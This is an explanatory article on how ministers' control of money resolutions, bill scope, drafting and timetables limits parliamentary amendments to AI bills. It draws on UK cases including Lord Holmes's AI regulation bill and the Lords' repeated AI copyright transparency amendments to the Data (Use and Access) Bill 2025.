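# How government control of amendments limits parliamentary scrutiny of AI bills

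## How a bill is amended and where the government has control

In a parliamentary system, the government needs the elected chamber's support to stay in office, and it writes most of the bills the chamber debates. Legislators outside the government shape those bills mainly by proposing amendments, which are changes to the wording. Ministers can limit what an amendment does, or prevent a vote on it, in several ways. Some rely on formal rules, such as the rule in many constitutions that only the government may propose new public spending. Others rely on the government's control of legal drafters and the parliamentary timetable.

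AI law now goes through this process in many countries. By 25 May 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) covered 68 countries, with activity ranging from inquiries to full regulatory statutes. Debates over AI bills often concern who will check what developers do, and the people who check are usually paid from public funds. Rules about public money can therefore determine which AI proposals a parliament discusses.

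### From draft to law

A government bill begins in a ministry. Officials settle the policy and send instructions to a drafting office, where government lawyers write bills and government amendments. In France the government must also get an opinion on the bill from the Council of State, its legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court, before sending it to parliament.

Introduction formally puts a bill's text before a chamber. According to the *Report on Legislative Initiative* (2008) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, every European constitution lets the executive introduce bills, and most also give that right to individual members of parliament. A few set a threshold. Latvia requires five members or a committee, and Germany's Bundestag requires five per cent of its members. A bill from a legislator who is not a minister is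 called a private member's bill. Such bills need debating time, so they seldom get far without government help.

The chamber then debates the bill's principle. Parliaments on the British model call this stage second reading, and members vote on whether the bill should proceed, without amending its text. A committee then examines the text clause by clause, though in France and Italy it does so before the full chamber opens its debate. The full chamber considers the text again, takes further amendments and holds a final vote. If there is a second chamber, it repeats much of this process. If the chambers disagree, the bill passes between them until they agree on one text or the constitution lets one of them prevail. During these exchanges, a chamber may reject the other's amendment and propose its own substitute, called an amendment in lieu.

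An amendment can delete words, replace them or add a new clause. In most parliaments any member can table (formally submit) one, and committees, party groups and ministers usually can too. A non-government amendment comes from an opposition member, an independent, or a government backbencher, who belongs to the governing party but holds no ministerial post. Because governments introduce most bills, the Venice Commission regards amendment as the main way parliaments now exercise legislative initiative.

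After an amendment is tabled, clerks or the presiding officer check it against the rules. If it breaks one, it becomes a barred amendment, which nobody may debate or vote on. If it follows the rules, it goes on a list. When the committee or chamber reaches it, a member moves it, others speak, a minister replies, and the members vote.

### An invented amendment

Suppose a government introduces a bill that requires companies building the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities before release. The companies report their own results, and nobody has the job of checking them. A backbencher tables a new clause creating an AI inspectorate with 50 staff, who would visit developers, examine the tests and keep a public register of models. If each post costs £100,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the inspectorate would cost £5 million a year.

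That assumption is close to a real costing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the EU's AI Act, gave new supervisory work to the European Commission's AI Office. In a financial estimate held in the register of the Council of the EU, the Commission put the need at 53 full-time staff and the total cost at about €7.7 million in 2027 and €8.2 million a year after that. It priced 48 extra staff at €2.64 million for six months, or roughly €110,000 per person per year. The package has since become law and gives the AI Office new powers of investigation, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

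The government can affect the inspectorate clause through the rules on money and scope, which can bar it, and through its control of drafting and time. Ministers can replace the clause with their own text or leave no time to debate it. If the clause reaches a vote, the government's majority may still defeat it.

### Money

Financial initiative is the rule that only the government may propose new public spending or taxation. Its best-known form comes from the British House of Commons, which ordered on 11 June 1713 that it would receive no petition for public money unless the Crown recommended it. One purpose, according to the Hansard Society's *Why does Parliament approve Government spending?*, was to stop members from seeking money for their own constituencies with little regard for the nation's finances.

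Members found a way round the order. They introduced bills that created paid posts and ended with a clause saying that Parliament would provide the money later. When the spending came up for approval, its opponents were told that Parliament had already agreed to it. Hansard, the published record of British parliamentary debates, reports that Acton Ayrton, the member for Tower Hamlets, attacked the practice on 20 March 1866. One of his examples was a cattle plague bill under which a "great army of inspectors" would have overseen the disinfecting of cattle trucks and slaughterhouses. He told the House that annual civil service spending had doubled to £9 million, and that ministers should not be able to excuse it by saying members had forced it on them. The House widened the order that day. The text in the House of Commons standing orders covers any motion for a "Charge upon the Public Revenue",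 including a charge that Parliament would fund later.

William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, supported Ayrton. He argued that the House would lose no real liberty because it could still formally ask the Crown to spend. He added that Britain had written the same rule into its colonies' constitutions, and that in Canada members' proposals for grants had become so "numerous and glaring" that a remedy was necessary. Sir George Bowyer agreed with the aim but warned that, under the proposed wording, ministers might treat a motion of no confidence over whether to continue a war as a motion about spending and refuse to let it proceed.

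Most parliamentary constitutions now contain some form of the rule, for reasons like Ayrton's. The government answers to parliament for the budget as a whole, so it claims control over what goes into it. The Venice Commission adds that the limits on members protect the budget's coherence and guard against "populist temptations". The rule's strictness varies widely. France forbids members' proposals that would raise public spending or cut revenue, while Spain and Moldova require the government's prior approval. In Poland the proposer may only have to state what the measure would cost. The Study of Parliament Group's *The Unified Budget* (1993) called the British version a greater constraint than any the Commons accepts in non-financial business.

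In the UK, an amendment to create a publicly funded inspectorate would need a money resolution, a Commons motion authorising the spending a bill would cause. Only a minister can move one, and it carries the Crown recommendation, the government's formal consent. According to *Financial Resolutions* (2023), the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's guide for its own drafting lawyers, a new publicly funded body or regulatory regime needs a money resolution, and an amendment needs it before anyone moves the amendment. The test is whether new spending *might* arise, even if a department expects to pay from its existing budget or from savings elsewhere. Administrative costs below £500,000 a year, which would cover four inspectors at £100,000 a post, usually count as notional, though the Office warns drafters to treat the figure with caution.

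The obvious ways for a backbencher to redesign the clause mostly fail. Giving the work to an existing publicly funded regulator adds to its functions, which also requires a money resolution. Charging AI developers a fee does not help either. The Commons treats a fee as a kind of tax if it pays for a new regulatory regime that benefits the public at large, and only a minister can move the resolution that authorises a tax. The bill for the Postal Services Act 2011 needed such a resolution because postal operators would pay for their own regulation. A levy that serves the industry itself can avoid this requirement, as one for a financial services compensation scheme did in 2010, but a levy for an inspectorate that protects the public from the industry would not qualify. A delegated power, which lets ministers make or change law later by regulation, does not avoid the need for a money resolution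 if ministers could use it to create the spending.

Amendments that create criminal offences or rights to sue are easier to table. A new offence generally needs no money resolution, even though police, courts and prisons will bear its costs, unless it would demand substantial and quantifiable extra resources. A change to the general law of contract or negligence does not need one either. A member worried about dangerous AI models can therefore propose an offence of releasing an untested model, or a right for injured people to sue, much more easily than an inspectorate to examine the tests. This is an odd result for AI in particular, because outsiders may have no means of knowing whether a company ran its tests properly, and an offence is a weak substitute for an inspector if nobody has the staff to detect it.

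This all assumes that the government's money resolution does not already cover the clause. Most government bills that cost money come with a resolution, and ministers choose its wording, which decides which amendments are in order. A resolution that authorises any spending by ministers under the Act may well cover the inspectorate, but one limited to a list of purposes will not. In 1934 the Speaker, who presides over the Commons, complained that detailed resolutions had left members "very much restricted in their powers to move Amendments" (Hansard, 1934). Aneurin Bevan asked to whom a private member could then look for protection, and the Speaker replied that the House was free to change its own rules. Three years later the government undertook not to draft its resolutions too restrictively. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel now describes narrow ones as exceptions, used for example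 when a bill sets an upper limit on spending. Ministers can also table a new resolution for any amendment they want to accept, so in practice the rule mainly restricts amendments the government opposes.

Like the inspectorate, many AI amendments require spending, but on a smaller scale. An audit requirement needs officials to commission the audits, or at least to read them. A register needs software and people to keep it up to date. Recent spending plans in Spain show what such work can cost. On 25 August 2026, the Spanish cabinet raised the limits on future spending so that the national AI supervisory agency could sign agreements and contracts, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The new commitments for 2027 came to €2.98 million, including €1 million for management support, €567,180 for a testing scheme in which companies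 try out AI systems under the regulator's supervision, and €100,000 for case-handling software.

A duty on ministers to publish a report costs far less, perhaps the time of a few civil servants, and would usually fall under the British threshold, which makes a request for a report one of the safest amendments a member can table. In France, the constitutional rule covers any increase in public expenditure, so even a modest register can be at risk.

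### Scope, drafting and time

Scope means the limits of a bill's subject, set by its text and title. Many parliaments bar amendments outside it. The Greek constitution, for instance, excludes additions unrelated to the bill's main subject. The inspectorate fits comfortably within a bill on testing AI models. If the government had instead introduced a bill to open public health data to AI researchers, the same clause would probably be out of order, however strong the case for it. Ministers decide what a government bill covers, so they also decide, within limits, what members can add to it. The effect is strongest where a government introduces no AI bill. Members must then look for a bill on data, crime or another subject that is broad enough to include their proposal.

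The presiding officer or a parliamentary official usually decides whether the scope rule or the money rule bars an amendment, and applies the same rules whichever party is in power. Ministers do not make the ruling, but they influence it by writing the bill and any resolution that the official must check the amendment against.

Drafting also gives the government control, though it doesn't bar any amendment. A backbencher's clause often has gaps. It may create inspectors without giving them a right to enter premises, or let them impose penalties without providing for an appeal. The minister can say, perhaps correctly, that the wording would not work, and promise a government version at a later stage. The backbencher, who has no comparable team of lawyers, commonly withdraws the clause in return. The government's version may create the same inspectorate with the gaps filled, or it may only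 give the minister a power to set one up by regulation, with no deadline and no staffing figure. Either way, members end up voting on the government's text. To judge whether it is an improvement, they need to compare the two versions closely rather than rely on the minister's assurance that the new clause meets the concern.

Control of time comes from the government's influence over the agenda. The Venice Commission points out that a bill has no effect until it reaches the agenda, and that most systems don't guarantee it a place there. Greece sets aside one day a month for private members' bills, and since a reform in 2008 France has given one sitting day a month to opposition and minority groups. Those days protect members' own bills but do little for amendments to government bills, where the usual difficulty is a deadline. If the committee has four sittings and the inspectorate clause comes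 after sixty other amendments, the committee may not reach it before the last sitting ends. Depending on the chamber's rules, the clause may then lapse without debate, or the chair may put it to the vote without discussion. The clause can fail this way without anyone ruling against it, and the opposition may be partly to blame if its members spent three sittings on the opening clauses.

### Barred and outvoted

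Losing a vote is different from being out of order. If the inspectorate clause reaches a vote and the government's members reject it, the minister has had to give reasons and members have had to take a side. A second chamber in which the government lacks a majority may pass the clause, only for the first chamber to strike it out again, but that is also a decision by elected members. The Venice Commission wrote in a 2019 checklist on the rights of the opposition that "the minority should have its say, and the majority should have its way." Defeat by a majority is consistent with both parts of that principle. If the clause is out of order, members cannot vote on it and have less opportunity to argue for it, although the member proposing it can still raise the idea in the debate on the bill's principle.

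| What happens to the clause | Who brings it about | Is there a vote on it? | Usual trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred on cost or scope | Clerks or the presiding officer, applying rules to a text that ministers wrote | No | A ruling or a list of inadmissible amendments, and sometimes nothing |
| Replaced | Ministers and their drafting office | Usually only on the substitute | Both texts, with the backbencher's withdrawn |
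| Unreached | The timetable, and members who used up the time | No, or a vote without debate | The amendment on the printed list, with no speeches about it |
| Outvoted | The government's majority | Yes | The debate and the result, often with names |

How much barring an amendment changes the final law depends on what would have happened without the bar. Where a government has a large and obedient majority, parliament would probably have rejected the inspectorate anyway, so the bar only prevents a public debate about it. The bar is more likely to change the law when the government has no majority or its own backbenchers might rebel.

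### The cases and their records

The United Kingdom, Italy, France, Ireland, Canada, Japan and South Korea are useful cases because each has had a recent AI or technology bill that left public records, such as amendment lists, committee minutes and rulings. Their differences also help with comparison. The British, Irish and Canadian parliaments share a procedural ancestry, while France and Italy have their own limits on amendments. Japan's AI law began as a cabinet bill, and South Korea's as a legislators' bill in a system with a directly elected president. France, Ireland and Italy belong to the EU, whose AI Act already sets the main duties on companies. Much of what their national laws still have to settle is who enforces those duties, which is where the public costs arise. The selection favours countries where an amendment was publicly contested, so these cases can show how the rules work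 but not how often they decide the outcome.

Parliamentary records are good evidence of what members tabled, how an official ruled and how members voted, but poor evidence of motive. A member may withdraw an amendment because they are satisfied, have made a private deal or expect to lose the vote. The number of barred amendments can also be misleadingly high or low. Some members table proposals they know will be barred because the refusal makes news, which inflates the count. Others ask the clerks first, learn that a proposal is out of order and never table it. For example, a backbencher who hears that 50 inspectors would cost too much may ask for a ministerial report on AI testing instead. The record then contains an amendment that met every rule, and perhaps a debate and a vote on it, but no mention of an inspectorate.

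## United Kingdom: money resolutions and the private member's AI bill

The UK has no general law on AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill for one in 2023 and again in 2025, and both times it stopped before the House of Commons considered it. The bill would have created a new regulator, so it would have needed a money resolution, which only a minister can move. Without one, a bill can stall. The Commons approved the principle of an earlier bill about parliamentary constituencies, but ministers never moved a resolution and the bill did not get out of committee.

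### How a resolution is made

Under Standing Order 49, the Commons must pass a resolution to authorise any charge on public funds. The House of Commons' *Standing Orders* (2019) dates the rule to 1707, six years before the first version of Standing Order 48, which requires the Crown to recommend the spending. Ireland's parliament has a similar device, the money message.

Standing Order 49, in UK Parliament's *Certain proceedings relating to public money*, covers money that Parliament votes to departments each year, payments directly from the Consolidated Fund (in effect the government's bank account) or the National Loans Fund, and the cancellation of debts owed to the Crown. An AI regulator would normally draw on the annual votes, because spending comes from them unless a bill provides otherwise.

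In its pamphlet for drafters, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel advises that extending the life of a publicly funded scheme needs a money resolution. A member who wanted to extend a two-year AI testing pilot to five years would therefore need one. Cancelling a planned saving is likely to need one too, even if the saving has not begun. Spending that an earlier Act and its resolution already authorise does not need a new one. For example, the bill that provided for the 2019 general election needed no new resolution, although the election cost a considerable amount.

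The Crown recommends the spending through an administrative procedure. A government lawyer drafts the resolution and sends it to the clerks of the Commons Public Bill Office for comment. The Financial Secretary to the Treasury, a junior minister, then initials a copy. The drafting office writes to the clerks asking them to table the motion, and the clerks treat that letter as notice that the Crown has recommended the spending.

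For a government bill, the House normally votes on the money resolution straight after second reading, without debate. If ministers bring it at a later sitting, members can debate it for up to 45 minutes. For a private member's bill, the vote usually comes after second reading and shortly before committee.

The House has to pass a money resolution before the committee reaches the clauses that cost money. The main spending provisions of a Commons bill are printed in italics to show that they are only provisionally part of the text. If the committee reaches one of these clauses and the House has not passed a resolution, the chair does not hold a vote on the clause or on amendments to it, unless the amendments would remove the cost. The committee can postpone the clause, or carry on and send the bill back to the House without it.

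### How the wording decides what members can propose

The Office's model resolution has two main parts. One authorises any spending by ministers under the Act, or "by virtue of" it, a phrase meant to cover less direct spending such as costs that arise from regulations. The other authorises any increase in spending under other Acts that results from the Act.

Suppose the money resolution for an AI testing bill covers only spending under the Act itself. A backbencher could propose an inspectorate inside the minister's department, because the resolution covers that spending. A proposal to give the same work to an existing regulator funded under a different Act would probably be out of order, even if it were cheaper. If the resolution also covered increased spending under other Acts, the committee could debate either proposal.

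Ministers sometimes word money resolutions more narrowly. The resolution for the NHS Funding Act 2020 covered only the amounts it named, so members could not propose larger ones. The resolution for the Personal Care at Home Act 2010 authorised extra spending under other Acts only for the bill's purpose as introduced.

An amendment that goes beyond the resolution is out of order because it would require members to approve a charge that the Crown has not recommended. A backbencher can't get round this by amending the resolution, since such an amendment cannot increase the charge.

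These are rules of Commons procedure rather than law. An Act passed without the right resolution would still be valid, so the clerks and chairs enforce the rules, not the courts.

### The constituencies bill, 2017–19

Labour MP Afzal Khan introduced the Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill to stop a government plan to cut the number of MPs from 650 to 600, as PoliticsHome's *Furious Tory MPs accuse ministers of 'abuse of power'* describes. Keeping the 50 seats would cancel a saving in public spending, because the public pays MPs' salaries and allowances.

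The bill passed second reading in December 2017 by 229 votes to 44. Its committee first met on 9 May 2018, when Khan told members that they could not "discuss a single issue of substance without a money resolution" (*Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2018, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates). On 16 May the committee agreed to meet every Wednesday that the House sat (Hansard, 2018), then adjourned because it could do nothing else. It was still meeting and adjourning on 31 October, when the chair again told members at its seventeenth sitting that they could not consider the clauses (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill (Seventeenth sitting) Debate*, 2018).

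In a Commons reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills*, the government said that it had a manifesto commitment to continue a review of constituency boundaries and that the Boundary Commission had not yet reported. It said going ahead with Khan's bill at that point would therefore not be appropriate, but it would keep the bill under review. It also relied on the Crown's financial initiative.

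Some of the government's own backbenchers objected. During an urgent question on 10 May (Parallel Parliament, *Private Members' Bills*, 2018), one Conservative told Andrea Leadsom, the Leader of the House, that ministers had broken undertakings to the Procedure Committee. He said they had promised that a money resolution would follow second reading "as night follows day". Leadsom answered that several other private members' bills were also waiting for committee. Valerie Vaz, for Labour, said that every standard work on Parliament described a money resolution as the normal next step (Vaz, 2018).

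On 19 June the House debated a motion to get the bill moving in committee, and Khan's side lost the vote. In the debate, one of Khan's critics, the Conservative member for Woking, asked whether any Labour government in the past 50 years had given a money resolution to an opposition member's bill on the constitution or boundaries. Khan, a new member, replied that he did not know the whole history, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill* (2018).

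That defeat weakens Khan's claim that ministers were defying the will of the House. Only 273 MPs had voted at second reading, and the 229 in favour were about a third of the Commons. When the question came back in June, the government won a majority. But the June vote was about procedure. MPs never had the chance to vote on the bill's clauses, and the government did not have to defeat it on its merits.

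UK Parliament's page for the *Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill* (2017) still shows the November 2017 text, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in October 2019. The following year the government reversed the planned cut in the number of MPs through its own bill, which became the Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020. Ministers moved a money resolution for that bill.

### Lord Holmes's bill

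Lord Holmes introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords on 22 November 2023. It would have required the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority by regulations. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists eleven functions for the Authority, including checking that existing regulators took account of AI, looking for gaps between their responsibilities, monitoring risks across the economy and accrediting independent auditors. Ministers would also have had to make regulations requiring businesses that used AI to appoint a responsible officer and open their systems to those auditors. Anyone training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they had used.

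Much of the bill depended on delegated powers. Ministers would write the regulations that set up the Authority, and could later change its functions or dissolve it after consultation, if both Houses approved. Even if the bill had passed, the government would have kept considerable control over the regulator.

At second reading on 22 March 2024, Holmes called the Authority "an agile, right-sized regulator", not a "huge, cumbersome" one (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). The bill would still have needed a money resolution in the Commons, because a body with eleven functions would surely have cost more than the £500,000 a year usually treated as notional. The bill also let ministers charge fees, which might have needed a tax resolution.

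No peer tabled an amendment. On 24 April Holmes therefore moved that the House skip the committee stage, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. The Lords never went through the text clause by clause, and their only change was a formal one about money.

That change was the privilege amendment. The Commons claims the right to make the first and final decisions on public money, and it also uses this claim to reject costly Lords amendments to other bills. To respect the claim, the Lords add a sentence to the final clause of bills that start in their House. They add it at third reading, without debate, and it declares that nothing in the Act "shall impose any charge on the people or on public funds". The sentence often contradicts the rest of the bill, as it did here. The Commons removes it in committee, but only after passing a money resolution,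 and the government has to table the amendment that removes it. Holmes's bill would therefore have needed ministers to act twice, once for the resolution and once for the amendment. If they had done neither and the bill had passed with the sentence still in it, the AI Authority it created could not have spent public money.

Under a stricter rule, only a minister can take up a Lords bill in the Commons if the bill's main object is to create a charge. Holmes's bill was mainly about regulation, so a backbench MP could probably have sponsored it.

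The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024 and sent it to the Commons. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024), Viscount Camrose, the minister, said the government did not support it. He did not rule out a law later, but thought the non-statutory approach was "still the right one for now". Twelve days later the Prime Minister called a general election, and the session ended on 24 May. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) record still lists the bill as in the Lords, neither defeated nor withdrawn.

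Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. The new session lasted until spring 2026, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading.

### Money, time or support

The need for a money resolution did not stop either version of the bill, because it would have arisen only in the Commons. In 2024 the bill ran out of time when the session ended two weeks after the Lords passed it. More time would probably not have saved it, because private members' bills from the Lords rarely get through the Commons and the government opposed this one. At second reading, one peer had asked ministers to find parliamentary time for the bill, but they were unlikely to do so for a law they thought premature.

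The 2025 version is harder to interpret. It did not get a second reading, even though it had more than a year and no election intervened. Peers' bills compete for a small number of debating slots, so this may be due as much to the shortage of slots as to the government. Ministers did not have to block the bill or explain a refusal to move a money resolution.

The change of government makes the lack of ministerial support clearer. At third reading in May 2024, Lord Leong, speaking for Labour in opposition, welcomed the bill's principles and said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Labour won the July election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session, contained no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital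 policy agenda but no AI bill*). Holmes again asked for a cross-sector AI law in the Lords on 4 June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *AI Regulation Bill*). The minister replied by pointing to a planned bill on regulating for growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

### The Joint Committee's call for a bill

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, asked for much the same thing. Its inquiry had lasted over a year and taken ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. The resulting report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. Its main complaint about the present system is that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and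 people who suffer harm can find that nobody is able to give them redress. Holmes made a similar argument for a gap analysis.

The committee can take evidence and publish reports, but it cannot introduce a government bill or authorise the cost of a regulator. One of its twelve members is Afzal Khan, whose own bill stalled when ministers declined to move a money resolution. The government had two months to respond, but it had published no reply by 17 November, three days after the deadline.

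Ministers were faster to answer a separate request from more than 70 MPs and peers, who asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligent AI proposed by Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee. The government replied that this was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

In October 2026 the government sought some AI powers of its own. It tabled a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in the law.

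A backbencher proposing the government's inspection clause would have had to rely on the bill's existing money resolution.

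## United Kingdom: AI and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Lord Holmes needed ministers to find time and money for his bill. In 2025, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, tried instead to add AI rules to a bill the government already wanted to pass. The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and the sharing of customer data. Kidron wanted the bill to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used to train their models.

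The Lords voted for her proposal five times between January and June, and the Commons removed or rejected it each time. Twice, the only official reason was that it would cost public money. The Act requires ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright, but it does not require AI developers to disclose their training material.

### The dispute over training data

Generative AI models learn from billions of examples of text, images and sound, many of them under copyright. In the UK, a copyright owner can normally sue a company that copies a work without permission. But the owner has to know what the company copied, and developers vary in how much they publish about their training data. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment that the final Act required, cites a survey of artists in which 22% had identified their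 work in AI training and 63% were unsure. Kidron's proposal would have left copyright law unchanged and let owners find out whether they had a case.

On 17 December 2024, while the Data (Use and Access) Bill was in the Lords, ministers opened a consultation on copyright and AI with four options: leave the law alone, require a licence for all AI training, let developers copy works freely for training, or let them copy unless the owner opted out. They said they preferred the opt-out, combined with transparency rules. Many writers, musicians and artists saw this as permission to take their work, and they turned to the bill as the most immediate way to oppose it.

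### How financial privilege works

Financial privilege is the Commons' claim to the final say on public money. It is the reason the formal sentence about charges was added to Lord Holmes's bill. The claim rests on two resolutions. In 1671 the Commons declared that the Lords should not alter the rate of a tax, and in 1678 that only the Commons could deal with bills granting taxes and funds to the Crown.

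According to the House of Commons' *Financial Privilege*, a note by two senior clerks, an official called the Clerk of Legislation decides whether each Lords amendment engages financial privilege, based on whether it would affect spending or impose a charge. Doubtful cases go to the Speaker, and ministers have no part in the decision. The chair then tells MPs which amendments engage privilege, and MPs debate and vote on them in the usual way.

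If MPs accept the amendment, the House waives its privilege and records the waiver in its official Journal. If they reject it, the House relies on its privilege. Ministers cannot choose which amendments engage privilege, but a government with a majority can usually decide whether the House waives it. The House often does. Between 2009 and 2012, clerks found that 266 Lords amendments engaged privilege, and the Commons accepted 223 of them, including all 115 on the Localism Bill. But governments table many Lords amendments themselves, so these figures are a poor guide to how the Commons treats amendments that ministers oppose.

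After a rejection, a small committee of MPs writes the reason that goes back to the Lords. When the amendment engaged privilege, the committee gives privilege as the only reason, even if MPs spent hours debating the policy. The clerks explain that adding a second argument might suggest that MPs had not noticed the cost, or did not attach much importance to their rights over money. The Commons used the standard wording again in March 2026, when it rejected twelve Lords amendments to a bill on National Insurance and pension contributions, according to Hansard's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill* (2026).

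When the Commons refuses a Lords amendment on grounds of privilege, it gives no further explanation and also limits how the Lords can respond. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the Lords do not insist on the amendment, although they may propose something else in its place. By convention, the replacement should not invite another refusal on those grounds, but the Lords decide how strictly to interpret this.

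A refusal based on financial privilege deprives the Lords of their strongest bargaining tool, at least for the amendment in question. Normally they can insist on their text. If the Commons then insists on rejecting it and neither side offers an alternative, the bill is lost, an outcome called double insistence. Governments dislike losing bills, so this risk gives ministers a reason to compromise.

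Under a harsher rule, the Speaker must treat a Lords amendment as rejected, without a debate or vote, if no money resolution covers its cost. This happened to an amendment to the Identity Documents Bill on 14 December 2010 (Hansard, 2010). The rule did not apply to Kidron's amendments because the Commons had passed a money resolution for the data bill at second reading, so MPs could debate and vote on them.

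### Four versions of the proposal

The bill included Kidron's original clauses when it reached the Commons. Commons amendment 49 deleted the clause on training data, and the Lords proposed a series of replacements, numbered 49B, 49D and 49F.

| Version | What it required | Lords vote | Commons vote | Privilege engaged? | Commons reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clauses | Regulations on transparency, enforced by the Information Commissioner | 28 January: 145–126 in favour | Removed in committee, March | Did not arise | None needed |
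| 49B | Regulations making developers publish their training data, with investigations and fines | 12 May: 272–125 in favour | 14 May: 297–168 against | Yes | Charges on public funds, with no further reason |
| 49D | Regulations making developers tell copyright owners how they used their works, with enforcement optional | 19 May: 289–118 in favour | 22 May: 195–124 against | Yes | Charges on public funds, with no further reason |
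| 49F | A ministerial statement and a draft bill | 2 June: 242–116 in favour; 4 June: 221–116 to insist | 3 June: 317–185 against; 10 June: rejected again, with a substitute | No | The statement was unnecessary, and three months was too soon for a draft bill |

The January vote was on a linked amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). It required the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to report on how well it carried out its new enforcement duties. The government used its majority on the Commons committee to remove the copyright clauses. On 7 May, when the bill returned to the full House, ministers promised an economic assessment of the consultation's options and a report on AI and copyright, both within 12 months.

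Amendment 49B was the most detailed of the replacements. Its text is in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments*, the official agenda for the last round. It would have required ministers to lay draft regulations within 12 months of the Act's passing. The regulations would have required any business that offered an AI model to a significant number of UK users, wherever it was based, to publish information about its training data and give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs in it. Businesses would also have had to name their crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages, and state what each was for. Ministers could have lightened the rules for small companies, but would have had to apply the bill's existing system of investigations and fines.

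The chair told MPs on 14 May that amendment 49B engaged privilege, which protects the Commons' right to refuse spending that the Lords has proposed, even when a money resolution would cover it. According to Hansard, Chris Bryant, the data minister, explained that anything needing a system of enforcement was likely to need spending. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, asked why privilege came up at all, since he had found no financial limit in the bill's money resolution. Bryant replied only that the House invoked privilege through the chair.

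The committee that wrote the reasons that evening had to send the Lords the standard privilege formula, even though one of its members, the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins, had just spoken in favour of 49B. MPs also rejected an amendment that evening about the meaning of "scientific research". That amendment did not engage privilege, and the reason given for rejecting it addressed its merits. According to the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, restricting the term as the Lords proposed "would not be appropriate".

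The shorter Amendment 49D still provided that ministers "must" make regulations, and that developers must give owners clear and accurate information about which works they had used and how they had obtained them. It dropped the rules on crawlers, provided only that the regulations "may" include enforcement, and moved the deadline to six months after the government's own report. Wishart and John Whittingdale, a Conservative, argued on 22 May that an optional enforcement power did not oblige anyone to spend money, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). But the clerks had concluded, without giving an explanation, that 49D engaged privilege. Even an optional power can need a money resolution, and ministers could have used this one to set up and fund an enforcement body.

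Kidron's amendment 49F no longer called for regulations. Within three months of publishing its report, the government would have had to make a statement to the Commons on the scale of copyright infringement by AI developers, its effect on the economy and the adequacy of existing powers. On the same day it would have had to publish a draft transparency bill and send it to committees of both Houses. Enforcement provisions were again mandatory in the draft, but Parliament could have ignored it and ministers would have had no duty to introduce it. Kidron told the Lords on 2 June that the government should have been backing 49D, and described 49F as a "just in case", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

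MPs rejected 49F the next day, after less than forty minutes of the hour available. Vaz (2025), in a summary on her website, gives the cost to public funds as the reason, but the official reason, 49G, does not mention money. It was that the economic assessment and the report would already cover what the statement would, and that a three-month deadline for draft legislation was not appropriate. After two refusals on grounds of privilege, the Lords now had an official argument to answer, and no convention stopped them from insisting.

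### The final exchange

On 4 June Kidron asked the Lords to insist on 49F. She said the House had not insisted on anything earlier in the dispute, largely because the Commons had twice relied on privilege "with a very low bar", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. Any loss of the bill would now be the Commons' decision, she said, since MPs could accept 49F, offer something else or insist in turn. She promised to accept whatever they did. The Lords agreed, giving as their only reason that they wanted the Commons to consider the matter again.

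On 10 June, the Commons offered a substitute that shortened the deadline for the two documents from 12 months to nine and required a progress statement within six months. It also extended the report to cover enforcement, including by a regulator, and AI systems developed abroad. Bryant promised that a group of MPs and peers would follow the work. The chair announced that nothing in the Lords' message engaged privilege, according to Hansard.

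The government had already offered nearly all of this. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in the Lords, described the changes on 2 June, and Kidron complained that she had not heard of them before that debate. Jones tabled them as amendments on 4 June, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), but peers voted to insist on 49F instead, which gained Kidron little beyond the parliamentary group.

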